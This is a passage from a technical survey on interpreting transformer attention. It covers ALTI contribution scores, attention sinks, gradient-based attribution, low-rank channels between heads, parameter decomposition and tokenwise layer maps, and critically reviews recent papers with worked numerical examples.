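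$$c_j = \frac{\max(0,\ \lVert y\rVert_1 - \lVert y - z_j\rVert_1)}{\sum_k \max(0,\ \lVert y\rVert_1 - \lVert y - z_k\rVert_1)}$$

Here $\lVert\cdot\rVert_1$ adds up the absolute values of a vector's entries. The three contributions sum to a vector of size 3 and lie at distances of 5, 6 and 1 from it. Only the third distance is less than 3, so the third contribution gets all the credit. Their method, ALTI, computes these scores in every layer and multiplies the resulting matrices as rollout does. It counts the residual vector as part of a position's own contribution, so it doesn't need rollout's assumption that the residual stream always accounts for half.

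ALTI was tested against other methods by deleting the words each ranked highest and measuring the average fall in the probability of the model's original classification. For BERT on film reviews, the probability fell by 0.31 with ALTI, 0.21 with the best gradient method and 0.09 with rollout. ALTI caused the largest fall for all three models and all four datasets tested. But a contribution that scores zero can still have an effect. In the example, removing $(-3,0)$ would change the sum from $(1,2)$ to $(4,2)$. ALTI also stops at the last layer's vector, so it doesn't show whether a word counts for or against a particular answer. Other measures extend the analysis to the MLP. For example, *Quantifying Context Mixing in Transformers* (2023) introduced Value Zeroing to score mixing across a whole encoder layer.

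Ferrando and Voita (2024), in *Information Flow Routes*, used the ALTI score to extract a small graph for each prediction. They start at the final position, keep every link whose score exceeds a threshold of a few percent, and repeat the step from each position they reach. On the repeated-names task in GPT-2 small, the graphs consisted largely of heads that patching had already identified. A few other heads appeared in nearly every graph, but they also appeared when the prompt contained three different names, much like the first-layer heads in Chen, Plaat and van Stein's rankings. The procedure took 5 seconds, compared with 8 minutes for an automated patching method.

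A second task shows how much the control input matters, even for this kind of measure. The model completes "The war lasted from the year 1732 to the year 17" with a number above 32. Earlier patching work used a starting year ending in 01 as the control, but Ferrando and Voita found the same heads active with that control, probably because the model still has to rule out 00. When the starting year ended in 00, the heads known for this task became less important.

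### Attention sinks

The separator token in BERT is an example of an attention sink, a position that receives a large share of attention from many others. In language models with a causal mask, the sink is often the first token, whatever that token is. Because the softmax weights must sum to one, a head cannot attend to nothing. In *A Unifying View of Attention Sinks*, Fesser, Jacobs and colleagues (2026) distinguish two uses of a sink. A head can attend to a position with a negligible value vector, so that its output is close to zero, or it can copy the content of one position to all the others, which they call broadcasting. Both uses produce the same vertical stripe in a plot of the attention weights.

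The values differ, however. Suppose every receiving position gives the sink $s$ a weight of at least $1-\varepsilon$, and no value is longer than $V$. The output at position $i$ is then $A_{is}v_s$ plus a remainder no longer than $\varepsilon V$. If the whole output is no longer than $\delta$, it follows that

$$\lVert v_s\rVert \le \frac{\delta + \varepsilon V}{1-\varepsilon}$$

If $\varepsilon = 0.1$, $V = 5$ and the output is zero, the sink's value vector has length at most 0.56. The other value vectors would need more weight to cancel a longer one.

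For a broadcasting sink, stack the head's outputs at all $n$ receiving positions into a matrix $O$, with one row per position. Let the column $a$ hold the weights on the sink and $R$ the weights on everything else. Then

$$O = a\,v_s^\top + R\,V_{\text{all}}$$

where $V_{\text{all}}$ contains all the values as rows. The first term has rank one, because each of its rows is a multiple of $v_s$. Its singular value is at least $\sqrt{n}\,(1-\varepsilon)\lVert v_s\rVert$, and no singular value of the second term exceeds $\sqrt{n}\,\varepsilon V$. If the sink's value has length 5 in the example above, the first term outweighs the second by at least nine to one, and the update is close to rank one. If the value is near zero, the first term vanishes and the bound says nothing about the rank. A low rank therefore indicates broadcasting only together with a value of ordinary size.

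Fesser and colleagues measure effective rank as the stable rank, which is the sum of the squared singular values divided by the largest squared singular value. For example, singular values of 3 and 1 give a stable rank of 10/9, or about 1.1. A stable rank near 1 is informative here because a head that reads different positions for different receivers has a higher stable rank. The rank of Goldwaser and colleagues' rank-one weight patches is not informative in this way.

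They then trained small models on two tasks that call for one use or the other. In the first, a single head must leave some vectors unchanged and cancel the rest. It learned to put 99% of its attention on a dedicated position when no update was needed, and 1% otherwise. The value there was about 125 times shorter than an ordinary one. In the second task, a two-layer model must find the position whose vector lies furthest along a fixed direction and add a rotated copy of that vector to every position. Both layers learned to attend mostly to the right position. The table gives the mean squared error after each intervention on one sink:

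| Intervention on the sink | Do-nothing head | Broadcast task, layer 1 | Broadcast task, layer 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.019 | 0.048 | 0.048 |
| Set its value to zero | 0.019 | 4.365 | 3.073 |
| Use the sink value from another input | 0.019 | 0.102 | 1.949 |
| Use an ordinary value from another input | 0.500 | 0.255 | 2.013 |
| Redirect its attention elsewhere | 0.144 | 0.589 | 2.269 |

The do-nothing head works just as well when its sink value is set to exactly zero, but fails when that value is replaced with an ordinary one. Both layers of the broadcasting model depend on their sinks, but only the second layer's sink carries the content to be copied. When Fesser and colleagues replaced the second layer's sink value with one from another input, the model's output moved toward what that input's content required, and the error against this new target fell from 1.91 to 0.23. The same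 swap in the first layer reduced the error only to 1.87. The attention patterns did not show this difference, since the two layers put 93% and 97% of their attention on the same position.

Both kinds of sink also occur in DINOv2, a family of transformers that process images as sequences of patches. In early and middle layers of one large version, most sinks have values less than a fifth of the ordinary length. In deeper layers, many have values of ordinary length and updates close to rank one. Removing these broadcasts changed the model's final vectors considerably, but replacing a sink's value with its average over images, or with its value from another image, had a much smaller effect. These heads seem to add nearly the same vector whatever the image shows. Under the exact split, such a vector belongs to the routing component because it comes from another position, although it carries little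 information about what that position contains.

Fesser and colleagues ran these tests on vision models, so it is still unknown how often sinks in language models broadcast. Which use is more common can also depend on the architecture. In their training runs, a gate that lets a head scale down its output directly reduced do-nothing sinks from 0.25 per image to none but raised broadcasting sinks from 0.09 to 3.80. Counting sinks without checking their values would have missed the drop in do-nothing sinks and made it look as if heads did nothing more of the time.

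### Attention compared with gradients

Another way to rank tokens ignores the attention pattern and asks how sensitive the output is to each token's embedding. Liu, Zadeoğlu and colleagues (2026), in *Jacobian Scopes*, score the token at position $s$ by

$$\lVert v^\top J_s\rVert_2,\qquad J_s = \frac{\partial y}{\partial x_s}$$

where $y$ is the final normalised vector at the predicting position and $x_s$ the token's embedding. The score is the largest shift along a chosen direction $v$ that a change of fixed small size in the embedding can cause. One backward pass, the procedure that computes gradients in training, gives the scores for all tokens. (The Jacobian lens, by contrast, averages such derivatives over many prompts.)

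The choice of $v$ determines what the score measures. If $v$ is the output matrix's row for "red", the score measures influence on the model's raw score for "red". Fisher Scope uses the direction in which a small change to $y$ most alters the whole distribution over next tokens. Temperature Scope uses the direction of $y$ itself, so it measures influence on the length of $y$, which controls how sharply the next-token probabilities concentrate on a few tokens.

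Liu and colleagues replaced the embeddings of each method's top 5%, 10% and 20% of tokens with zeros and measured how far the probability of the correct next token fell. They tested six models of 1 to 4 billion parameters on two datasets, English passages and German-English translations. Fisher or Temperature Scope significantly outperformed earlier gradient methods in 10 of the 12 combinations of model and dataset, though often by small margins. For Qwen2.5-1.5B on the English passages, a score based on the fall in log-probability was 1.86 for Temperature Scope, 1.72 for the best earlier method and 0.35 for random tokens. The comparison included no attention-based measure, so it doesn't show whether attention-based or gradient-based measures work better in such models.

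Gradients can also shrink when the model is confident in its prediction. Xu and colleagues proved that the gradient of a token's log-probability is at most $\sqrt2\,(1-p)$ times the size of the Jacobian of the raw output scores, where $p$ is the token's probability. If the model is 99.9% sure of "red", this gradient is tiny for every word in the prompt, including the one that determined the answer. The factor is the same for every word, so their ranking doesn't change, but a fixed threshold for "no influence" would discard them all. The Scopes avoid this factor by differentiating quantities computed before the softmax.

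In *Emergent Structure in the Marginal Attention Space of Language Models*, Maiorca, Nelson and Locatello (2026) measured directly how well attention and gradients agree. For each token in a text, they added up the attention it receives from all later positions and from all heads in the model, weighting each head's attention by the length of what it copies. They compared this total with the token's total influence on the model's output scores at all positions, estimated from the Jacobian:

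$$a_s \propto \sum_{h}\sum_{t\ge s} A^h_{ts}\,\lVert W^h_O v^h_s\rVert,\qquad j_s \propto \sum_{t\ge s}\lVert J_{ts}\rVert_F$$

The subscript $F$ marks the Frobenius norm, the square root of the sum of the squared entries. The average effect of a token's position was first removed, so that a shared preference for early tokens could not produce the agreement. Over 85 documents with the small model Qwen2.5-0.5B, the two rankings correlated at 0.635. The correlation was 0.534 without the value lengths, and 0.022 when the attention and Jacobian came from different documents.

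The attention measure and the Jacobian should agree to some extent. In a single layer with a fixed attention pattern, a head's part of the Jacobian is $A_{ts}W_{OV}$. Multiplying the source vector by this matrix gives a vector whose length is exactly the head's term in the attention total. The attention measure adds up these lengths, while the Jacobian measure adds up the heads' matrices and then takes the size of the result, so the two diverge if heads cancel each other. In four trained models, Maiorca and colleagues found that the combined matrices were at most 17% smaller than they would have been if the heads' matrices were perpendicular, so cancellation was modest. Their argument for several layers is only heuristic.

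The correlation is weaker evidence about a particular model than it may seem, because attention totals from 67 models agree closely on which tokens in a text matter. The average correlation between one model and the consensus of the rest is 0.87. Maiorca and colleagues also computed the Jacobian influence in Mamba and RWKV models, which have no attention, and it matched the transformers' consensus about as well as a transformer's own influence did. Part of the agreement must therefore come from the text, in which some words are useful to any good predictor. The totals also cover every prediction in a document, so they do not show which word led to one particular answer.

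### Is attention an explanation?

Researchers have argued since 2019 about whether attention weights explain a model's predictions. Jain and Wallace published *Attention is not Explanation*, and Wiegreffe and Pinter replied with *Attention is not not Explanation*. Abnar and Zuidema argued that equating attention with explanation is wrong, but that attention can still offer meaningful interpretations. Two years later, Ferrando and colleagues described the conclusions of this research as contradictory.

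Some of the disagreement comes from the word "explanation", which can mean where information could have come from or how much each source mattered. Xu and colleagues' result that small changes travel only along chains of attention concerns possible sources, and it rarely rules any out, since every visible position gets some weight. Explaining how much a source word mattered requires predicting what would happen if that word were different. Raw weights in the later layers of the verb model predicted this badly, and RIFT predicted it fairly well on retrieval tasks, so whether attention provides this kind of explanation depends on the measure and the task as much as on attention itself.

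Kobayashi and colleagues' findings suggest a partial defence of attention, namely that researchers had read the weights without the values. But including the values can still give the wrong ranking, because heads can cancel each other. Xu and colleagues give an example with two pieces of text. One head gives the first piece a weight of 0.6 and the second 0.4. Another head attends only to the first piece and writes -0.6 times what the first head would copy from it at full weight. The first piece therefore contributes 0.6 - 0.6 = 0 in total, and the second contributes 0.4. Because every head attends to the first piece at least as much as to the second, any score that can only rise with attention will rank the first piece at least as high. Summing the lengths of the contributions will also rank it at least as high. The exact split ranks the pieces correctly because it adds the vectors before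 measuring them.

With enough labelled examples, attention can still support statistical predictions. Xu and colleagues trained a simple classifier to predict which inserted pieces of a prompt a model's output uses. The classifier takes each head's attention as a separate input and can give it a negative weight. They set its threshold to miss about 1% of the pieces that the output used. On software projects absent from the training data, it correctly classified 44% to 66% of the unused pieces, depending on the model. Weighting attention by value length did not improve the results on Qwen3-8B, perhaps because the classifier already learns how much each head matters. The labels record whether the output visibly reflects a piece of text, so the classifier's success does not reveal the mechanism inside the model.

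An experimenter has to intervene to establish that a particular answer depended on a particular link, for instance by blocking the link during a run (attention knockout). Interventions can miss dependencies too. If a prompt contains the same fact twice, deleting either copy may leave the answer unchanged. When Xu and colleagues deliberately duplicated content, the effect of deleting a single piece separated used from unused pieces with a score of only 54 to 69 (50 is chance and 100 is perfect), while the attention-based classifier scored 99 to 100.

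## Finding the few directions that carry the information

The vector a head writes has 768 entries in GPT-2 small and 4,096 in Llama-3.1-8B. If only a few directions in it affect the answer, finding them would show what the head passed on. Researchers often call attention "low-rank", which can mean three things. A head's weight matrices have low rank because of their shape. The outputs of a whole attention sublayer, collected over many texts, lie mostly in a subspace with fewer dimensions than the residual stream. The information one head passes to another in a particular task may occupy only one or two directions. None of these claims implies the others, so each needs its own evidence.

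The architecture limits each head's OV and QK matrices in GPT-2 small to rank 64, as in the 2017 transformer. But each layer has 12 heads, so together they could still write to all 12 × 64 = 768 dimensions of the residual stream.

### How much of the stream attention writes to

To find out how much of this space attention uses in practice, Wang, Ge and colleagues (2026), in *Dimensional Collapse in Transformer Attention Outputs*, collected 10 million attention outputs from a middle layer of Llama-3.1-8B, along with as many MLP outputs and residual-stream vectors. They subtracted the mean from each set, computed the singular values $\sigma_k$ and summarised them with an effective rank based on entropy:

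$$p_k = \frac{\sigma_k}{\sum_j \sigma_j},\qquad \mathrm{erank} = \exp\Big(-\sum_k p_k \log p_k\Big)$$

This entropy measure equals $n$ when $n$ singular values are equal and the rest are zero. For singular values of 3 and 1, it is about 1.75, whereas the stable rank that Fesser and colleagues used for sinks is 1.1. By the entropy measure, attention outputs used about 60% of the available dimensions, while MLP outputs and the residual stream used about 90%. The gap also appeared in GPT-2, Gemma 2 and Qwen 3.

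A second test measured how many directions the model needs. Wang and colleagues replaced the attention output with zeros, then restored its singular directions in order of size. Restoring 39.1% of the dimensions recovered 99% of the lost performance, compared with 95.3% for MLP outputs and 96.9% for the residual stream. The model has 4,096 dimensions, so attention still needs about 1,600 directions, which is few only relative to the other two. Zeroing the whole residual stream also does far more damage than zeroing one layer's attention output, so the remaining 1% is a smaller error for attention. Attention therefore needed fewer directions even though the 99% threshold was stricter for it.

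Part of the explanation lies in the output projection, the large matrix $W^O$ that turns the joined results of all heads, $Z$, into the attention output $O = ZW^O$. For a unit direction $e$ in the residual stream, let $v = W^O e$ and let $\hat v$ be $v$ scaled to length one. Then

$$\mathrm{Var}(Oe) = \lVert v\rVert^2\;\mathrm{Var}(Z\hat v)$$

So the output can vary little along $e$ either because the heads' results vary little along $\hat v$ or because the projection shrinks that direction. Wang and colleagues found that the largest singular values mainly reflect the heads' results, while the projection causes most of the decline among the smallest. They suggest that heads write to overlapping subspaces. If two heads each write to 64 directions and share 20 of them, together they cover 108 directions instead of 128.

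The finding helps in training sparse autoencoders, which express an activation as a sum of a few features from a large learned set. When a million features were used for attention outputs, 87% of them never became active. Starting the features inside the subspace that attention uses and also changing the optimiser reduced this to under 1%.

A low-rank update can still increase the number of dimensions that the token vectors span. Suppose two positions hold $(1,0)$ and $(2,0)$, and attention adds $(0,1)$ to the second. The update has rank one, but the vectors now span two dimensions instead of one. *How Language Models Compress and Compare* (2026) reports an effect like this in Pythia-2.8B and Qwen2.5-7B on multiple-choice questions. At the layer where the token vectors were most compressed, attention raised their effective rank by 5.4% on average and the MLP lowered it by 6.6%. Both averages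 have wide uncertainty ranges, but the signs were the same in all six combinations of model and dataset.

### Channels between particular heads

Even 1,600 directions are far too many to describe one message from one head to another. To find narrower channels, researchers compare what an earlier head writes with what a later head reads. Elhage and colleagues proposed a composition score for this,

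$$C = \frac{\lVert R\,W\rVert_F}{\lVert R\rVert_F\,\lVert W\rVert_F}$$

where $W$ is the earlier head's OV matrix and $R$ is the later head's QK matrix (transposed where necessary) or OV matrix. The score is high if the directions that $W$ writes most strongly are also those that $R$ reads most strongly.

Merullo and colleagues tested the score on GPT-2 small in *Talking Heads*, using heads that earlier patching had shown to work together on repeated names. The score did not reliably distinguish these pairs of heads from random pairs. They then split the writing matrix into its 64 rank-one pieces, one per singular value, and scored each separately. When paired with the mover head 9.9, one piece of head 8.6 (layer 8, head 6, counting from zero) scored five standard deviations above the average for head 8.6. Head 8.6 is one of the inhibition heads, which steer the mover head away from the repeated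 name. The other inhibition heads also had one or two dominant pieces.

This shows only that head 9.9 can read what the inhibition heads write there. To test whether it does, Merullo and colleagues set one singular value at a time to zero and measured how much more the mover attended to the right name than to the wrong one. Removing the highest-scoring piece usually cut this difference by 7% to 14%, although head 7.3 was an exception.

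They also replaced an inhibition head's entire output with a multiple of one of its write directions. Scaling a direction from head 8.10 one way made the mover head attend less to the first name in the sentence, and scaling it the other way made it attend less to the second, whichever name was repeated. The inserted vector came from the weights and contained nothing about the prompt, so it can't have carried a name and instead indicated a position. Random heads and other components of the same heads did not have this effect.

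The channel from a duplicate-token head to the inhibition heads used two directions. The third connection examined, from previous-token heads to the keys of induction heads, showed no comparably small channel. So some messages between heads take up one or two directions, but not all necessarily do.

Why did the score for whole matrices fail? Its square is a weighted average,

$$C^2 = \sum_{k,l} p_k\, q_l \cos^2\theta_{kl}$$

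where $\theta_{kl}$ is the angle between the reader's $k$th input direction and the writer's $l$th output direction, and $p_k$ and $q_l$ are their shares of the squared singular values. A match in a faint direction hardly counts, even if an important signal travels along it. Yamagiwa, Takase and Shimodaira (2026), in *Measuring Affinity between Attention-Head Weight Subspaces via the Projection Kernel*, therefore drop the weights and measure only how far two subspaces overlap. In GPT-2 small, their measure and the composition score rank all head pairs similarly, with correlations of 0.84 to 0.89. Among pairs in the top 3% of either measure, the correlations fall to between -0.25 and 0.19. These are the pairs a researcher would choose to investigate, and more of the overlap measure's top pairs involve heads known from the repeated-names task.

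The whole-matrix score can still be useful when many scores are combined. In *The Communication Map of a Transformer*, Wang (2026) computed it in seven models for every possible pair of writer and reader, including single MLP neurons. If a pair's directions were unrelated, $C^2$ would average $1/d$ in a stream of $d$ dimensions. Between 70% and 89% of head pairs were far from this value, some of them below it. Wang then pooled the scores of all heads to find a two-dimensional subspace of the residual stream. In six models with up to 6.9 billion parameters, deleting this subspace removed 82% to 96% of induction, the ability to continue a sequence that appeared earlier. Induction therefore depends on this subspace, but the deletion doesn't show what information it carries. Wang notes that the map includes every channel the weights permit, whether or not a given text uses it.

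### Which directions a head uses on a given prompt

Franco and Crovella (2024), in *Sparse Attention Decomposition Applied to Circuit Tracing*, brought in the prompt by splitting the attention score itself. Ignoring biases and scaling, the score between receiving position $t$ and source position $s$ is

$$x_t^\top W_{QK}\, x_s = \sum_{k=1}^{64} \sigma_k\,(x_t^\top u_k)(v_k^\top x_s)$$

A term is large only if the receiving vector contains $u_k$ and the source vector contains $v_k$. Franco and Crovella find the largest set of terms that adds up to zero or less, treat it as noise, and keep the rest as the signal. If the terms are 9, 6, 2, 1, -1 and -3, the last four add up to -1, so the signal is 9 and 6.

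When a head in GPT-2 small gave one source most of its attention, this rule usually kept 20 terms or fewer, and often two or three. The inhibition head 8.6 repeatedly used about six terms. A previous-token head mostly used one, while a duplicate-token head used many, presumably because comparing whole words requires most of their features. The terms that mattered changed with the input and were not always those with the largest singular values.

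The rule itself favours small sets, since negative terms can cancel many positive ones, so the interventions are stronger evidence than the size of the sets. Franco and Crovella removed from an earlier head's output only the part that lay in a later head's selected directions. This almost always made GPT-2 worse at choosing the right name, and adding the part a second time made it better. The edits barely changed the vectors. When Franco and Crovella altered only the later head's input, the cosine similarity between the old and new vectors was usually above 0.999.

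None of this explains why singular vectors should correspond to anything the model represents. Franco, Loughridge and Crovella (2026), in *Singular Vectors of Attention Heads Align with Features*, studied this in a small model whose features they could observe directly. They trained a head to attend when feature $x_1$ was present at the receiving position and $y_1$ at the source. They proved that, under their assumptions, the trained QK matrix has rank one and its singular vectors satisfy

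$$u_1 \propto (XX^\top)^{-1}x_1,\qquad v_1 \propto (YY^\top)^{-1}y_1$$

where the columns of $X$ and $Y$ are all the features that can occur at each position. If the features spread evenly in all directions, $XX^\top$ is a multiple of the identity and $u_1$ points exactly along $x_1$. Otherwise it may not. Suppose the receiving position has two possible features, $x_1 = (1,0)$ and $x_2 = (1,1)$. Then

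$$XX^\top = \begin{pmatrix}2&1\\1&1\end{pmatrix},\qquad (XX^\top)^{-1}x_1 = \begin{pmatrix}1\\-1\end{pmatrix}$$

This vector is at 45 degrees to $x_1$ and perpendicular to $x_2$. The head responds to the part of $x_1$ that $x_2$ does not share, so labelling its singular vector "feature $x_1$" would be only partly right. With several pairs of features, the singular vectors can align with the features only if the features are also nearly perpendicular to each other, because singular vectors always are. In the small model, training made the relevant features nearly perpendicular.

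### Keeping only the directions a task needs

In *Beyond Components*, Ahmad, Joshi and Modi (2025) used an optimiser to choose the directions, rather than a rule. They decomposed every attention and MLP matrix in GPT-2 small and multiplied each singular value by an adjustable number between 0 and 1. The optimiser then lowered as many of these numbers as it could while keeping the model's predictions close to the original ones, as measured by the Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence, which is zero when two probability distributions are identical. They used three tasks: the repeated names task, choosing a year later than a given one, and choosing "he" or "she".

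| Task | Directions kept | KL divergence | Exact match with full model | Accuracy, masked / full |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Repeated names | 8.7% | 0.21 | 77% | 70% / 79% |
| Later year | 4.8% | 0.23 | 33% | not given |
| Pronoun | 3.2% | 0.13 | 86% | 75% / 77% |

A divergence of 0.21 means that the masked model gives the full model's tokens about 81% of their original probability, as a geometric average. The result for pronouns is good, but the masked model usually predicts a different year from the full model. That isn't necessarily an error, since several years can be right, but the mask doesn't reproduce the full model's exact choice.

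The percentages are also easy to misread, because in the OV and MLP matrices Ahmad and colleagues filled the unselected directions with activations from a matched control prompt instead of deleting them. Those activations still supplied grammar, topic and everything else the two prompts share. The kept directions are therefore those needed to convey the difference between the prompts. Generating the whole prediction without the control activations could require many more directions.

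The mask also kept directions that ranking by singular value would have excluded. In head 9.6, another mover, the strongest direction responds mostly to the first token of the text, with activations 20 to 25 times those of later tokens. The seventh direction separates names from action words, and the 28th responds to names in particular. The learned mask reproduced the model's predictions much better than keeping the directions with the largest singular values did.

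### Heads as gated channels

Cho, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Contextualization by Reinterpreting Attention Head Channels*, consider the QK and OV directions together and treat a head as a set of gated channels. They write

$$W_{QK} = \sum_i \lambda_i\, q_i k_i^\top,\qquad W_{OV} = \sum_j \omega_j\, o_j v_j^\top$$

For a strong transfer, the receiving vector must match some $q_i$ and the source vector $h_s$ must match the corresponding $k_i$, which raises the attention score. The source vector must also have a component along some $v_j$, or the head will copy little. Before attention weighting, the copied vector has length $\sqrt{\sum_j \omega_j^2 (v_j^\top h_s)^2}$. In Llama 3.2-1B, for example, one head attends strongly from "pumpkin" to an earlier "Halloween", and setting a single singular value of its QK matrix to zero weakened that attention.

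Cho and colleagues wanted a general account of which words send information and which receive it. They tested ten models, from BERT to models with about 30 billion parameters, on 800 words from 16 categories. To measure how much information a word carries by itself, they put it into 150 questions, such as one about the gender of the person named, and calculated how much the model's answers differed from its average answers over all 800 words. Famous names and rare words scored high, and common or unspecific words scored low.

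Cho and colleagues then placed each word in 128 sentence templates and compared its vectors across the sentences. The vectors of less informative words varied more, which they interpret as absorbing more context. This is intuitive, since "he" needs context to identify a person and "Newton" doesn't. More informative words also had larger components along the leading $k$ and $v$ directions, which should make them stronger sources. These are tendencies across many words, and the match between two particular words also matters. For example, in a patching test, animate nouns changed the vector of a following "who" more than that of a following "which".

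Cho and colleagues' measure of absorption has a weakness. It uses cosine similarity, which depends on the angle between vectors, so it measures incoming content relative to what a vector already contains. Suppose two words each receive a vector of length 1 at a right angle to their own. A word vector of length 1 turns by 45 degrees, but one of length 3 turns by only 18. Informative words might therefore seem to absorb less because the model has added more information about the words themselves, even if attention brings them just as much.

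### One behaviour across several heads

Singular vectors may not match the model's structure, because they must be perpendicular, each belongs to one head, and a head in GPT-2 small can have only 64 of them. Parameter decomposition drops these restrictions. It splits each weight matrix into a sum of learned rank-one matrices. As few of these as possible should be needed on any given input, and removing any combination of the others should leave the model's output nearly unchanged.

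*Decomposition of Small Transformer Models* (Christensen and Smith, 2025) applied an early version of this method to a two-layer model with one head per layer. The model had to find the earlier occurrence of a special token and repeat the token that came after it. Five of the six query, key and value matrices needed only one piece each, including all the query and key matrices, which determine where the heads read. The value matrix in the second layer needed 11, probably because it must convey which of 128 possible tokens to repeat. Keeping only the largest singular directions instead took more directions than pieces to match the model's output.

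In *Interpreting Language Model Parameters*, Bushnaq and colleagues scaled the approach to a four-layer language model with 67 million parameters. They trained the decomposition against removals chosen to do as much damage as possible, so a piece that seems unnecessary is less likely to be important. One head in the second layer looks like a typical previous-token head, with about 60% of its attention on the token just before. But the decomposition attributes this behaviour to one query piece and one key piece that span several heads. When they removed the query piece, attention to recent tokens fell sharply in every head that had attended to them strongly. Removing other query pieces had no noticeable effect on attention to recent tokens.

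These heads share a rule for where to read, but they seem to copy different information. The subspaces their OV matrices read from overlap about as much as random subspaces, or slightly less. Bushnaq and colleagues suggest that spreading the behaviour over several heads lets the model carry forward more of the previous token's vector than one head could. The typical previous-token head also has other functions. The same query piece, paired with a different key piece, directs several heads to earlier punctuation and line breaks.

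This weakens the case for treating a head as the basic unit when identifying routing components. The attention output still splits exactly into contributions from each head, but one head's contribution needn't correspond to one function. If disabling a previous-token head changes little, other heads may be doing the same thing.

However, the query piece is necessary on 96.7% of tokens, so it acts almost like a constant. A less radical interpretation is therefore possible, in which several heads each have their own preference for recent tokens and merely read the same near-constant direction. The method groups weights by the direction they read, so it would combine these heads' weights into one piece, and removing that piece would affect all the heads at once. Removing one head's share at a time and measuring whether the effects on the model's predictions add up would help decide between the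 two interpretations.

### From few directions to function

Even if activations vary mostly along a few directions, those directions may not be the ones that carry the information. The number of directions also depends partly on how one counts. For example, if a matrix has 768 singular values, one equal to 100 and the others equal to 1, the largest direction has 93% of the variance, so one direction is enough to keep 90%. But the matrix's entropy-based effective rank is about 510, and its rank is 768.

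In real models, a single direction often accounts for most of the variance. According to *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders* (2026), one direction accounts for 93% to 94% of the variance in Pythia-1.4B at layers 3 and 12, but only 11% in the final block. A few activations with extreme values can produce this pattern. In the image model DINOv2, one direction has 96% of the variance across image patches, and adding a few extra positions for the model to use as working space reduces that share to about 4%. Wang and colleagues found that the residual stream uses 90% of its dimensions, but they first subtracted the mean and excluded vectors of extreme length. Without those steps, the result could have been quite different.

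The choice of inputs can limit how many directions an analysis finds. *Beyond Accuracy* (2026) compares ways to find the directions that distinguish languages in a model. One method averages the activations for each of eleven languages and analyses the differences between the averages. Eleven averages span at most ten dimensions after their common mean is subtracted, so this method would find a "low-dimensional language subspace" even in random data. Similarly, 256 prompts with one vector each yield at most 255 directions after centring. A narrow set of prompts also varies in few ways, so Franco and Crovella repeated their count on ordinary text and found that the number of terms was still small.

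Even a careful count doesn't show which directions matter. Salfati (2026), in *Variance Is Not Importance*, kept only the directions of largest variance in the middle layers of GPT-2 and measured perplexity, which is roughly the number of equally likely tokens the model is choosing among:

| Directions kept | Share of variance | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|
| 8 | about 95% | 3,441 |
| 64 | about 99% | 524 |
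| 256 | about 99.9% | 145 |
| all 768 | 100% | 47 |

Discarding 0.1% of the variance tripled the perplexity. Variance doesn't measure how strongly later layers respond to a direction, and neither does the length of a term in the exact split.

*Geometric and Behavioral Stratification in Transformer Residual Streams* (2026) reports that, at the final layer, the direction that determines the prediction lies 73 to 82 degrees from the main axes of variance. Random directions in a space of this size are also close to perpendicular, so these angles alone aren't evidence that training separates the two. Salfati's comparison in Mistral 7B has the same problem. The 128 directions of largest variance at a middle layer overlapped by only 4% with the 128 that best predict the final layer's output. But two random sets of 128 directions in that model's 4,096-dimensional stream would overlap by about 3%,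 if overlap means the average share of one set's directions that lies in the other. The directions used for prediction therefore don't seem to be especially separate from the high-variance ones, but knowing the high-variance directions is little help in finding them.

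## Describing layers with position-blind and averaged maps

Researchers can also study a layer without examining its heads or weights. They record the vectors that enter and leave it and look for a simple function that turns one into the other. One such function, a tokenwise map, computes a position's next vector from that position's current vector alone. The map can still capture content that came from other positions, so the part it fails to predict may not be the whole routing component. Another approach averages the model's own derivatives over many texts, which gives a single matrix for the typical effect of a vector on later computation. This matrix is also a convenient summary, but averaging can cancel out content that came from other positions.

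### Fitting a tokenwise map to each layer

Yoo (2026), in *On the Geometric Structure of Layer Updates in Deep Language Models*, writes the vector that leaves a layer as

$$x_t^{(\ell+1)} = T\big(x_t^{(\ell)}\big) + r_t,\qquad T(x) = A(x)\,x$$

where $r_t$ is the remainder and the matrix $A(x)$ may differ from one region of the residual stream to another. To find the matrix for a given vector, Yoo searches a collection of recorded vectors for the 64 that point in the most similar directions. The fitted map is the one with the smallest total squared error over these neighbours:

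$$\min_{A}\ \sum_{j=1}^{64} \big\lVert x_j^{(\ell+1)} - A\,x_j^{(\ell)} \big\rVert^2$$

Yoo tried several classes of map. Diagonal matrices with non-negative entries can only stretch or shrink each coordinate, and orthogonal matrices can only rotate or reflect. Low-rank matrices, with a rank of up to 64, are more flexible, and small MLPs can also represent nonlinear functions. The vectors came from running seven models on Wikipedia articles, with about 17,000 pairs per layer. The models were DistilGPT2, four Pythia models and two Mamba models, which have no attention.

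The tokenwise update $T(x)-x$ pointed in nearly the same direction as the full update. The remainder made an angle of over 60 degrees with it for many tokens. Yoo then replaced a layer's output with $T(x)$, ran the remaining layers and used the KL divergence to measure how much the model's predictions changed. The table gives the rank correlation between the size of the fitting error and this change, averaged over layers, for maps of rank 64.

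| Model | Correlation of error with output change |
|---|---|
| DistilGPT2 | 0.32 |
| Pythia-70M | 0.91 |
| Pythia-410M | 0.84 |
| Pythia-1B | 0.80 |
| Pythia-1.4B | 0.88 |
| Mamba-130M | 0.61 |
| Mamba-370M | 0.87 |

Yoo concludes that most of a layer's update is a structured tokenwise change, but that the computation most important to the output is concentrated in the remainder.

The geometric findings are weaker evidence for this than they look. Suppose the tokenwise update is $(5,0)$ and the remainder is $(0,1)$. The full update is then $(5,1)$, which is only about 11 degrees from the tokenwise update, while the remainder is 90 degrees from it. So a short remainder perpendicular to the tokenwise update can produce both the close alignment of the full update and the wide angle of the remainder.

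Least squares also favours right angles. When an unrestricted linear map minimises the squared error, the remainders of the fitted points satisfy

$$\sum_j r_j\, x_j^\top = 0 \quad\Longrightarrow\quad \sum_j r_j\cdot (A x_j - x_j) = 0$$

Over the fitted points, the remainder therefore has an average dot product of zero with the tokenwise update, whatever the layer does. The dot product may not be exactly zero for restricted maps, single tokens or tokens outside the fit. But unrelated directions in a space with hundreds of dimensions are nearly perpendicular anyway, so an angle near 90 degrees doesn't show that the remainder is a distinct kind of computation.

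The correlation with output change also has a simple explanation. Replacing a layer's output with $T(x)$ subtracts the remainder, so a larger remainder means a larger edit, and larger edits usually change the model's output more. Random errors of the same size would be a useful control, but Yoo does not report one.

### Why the remainder is not the routing component

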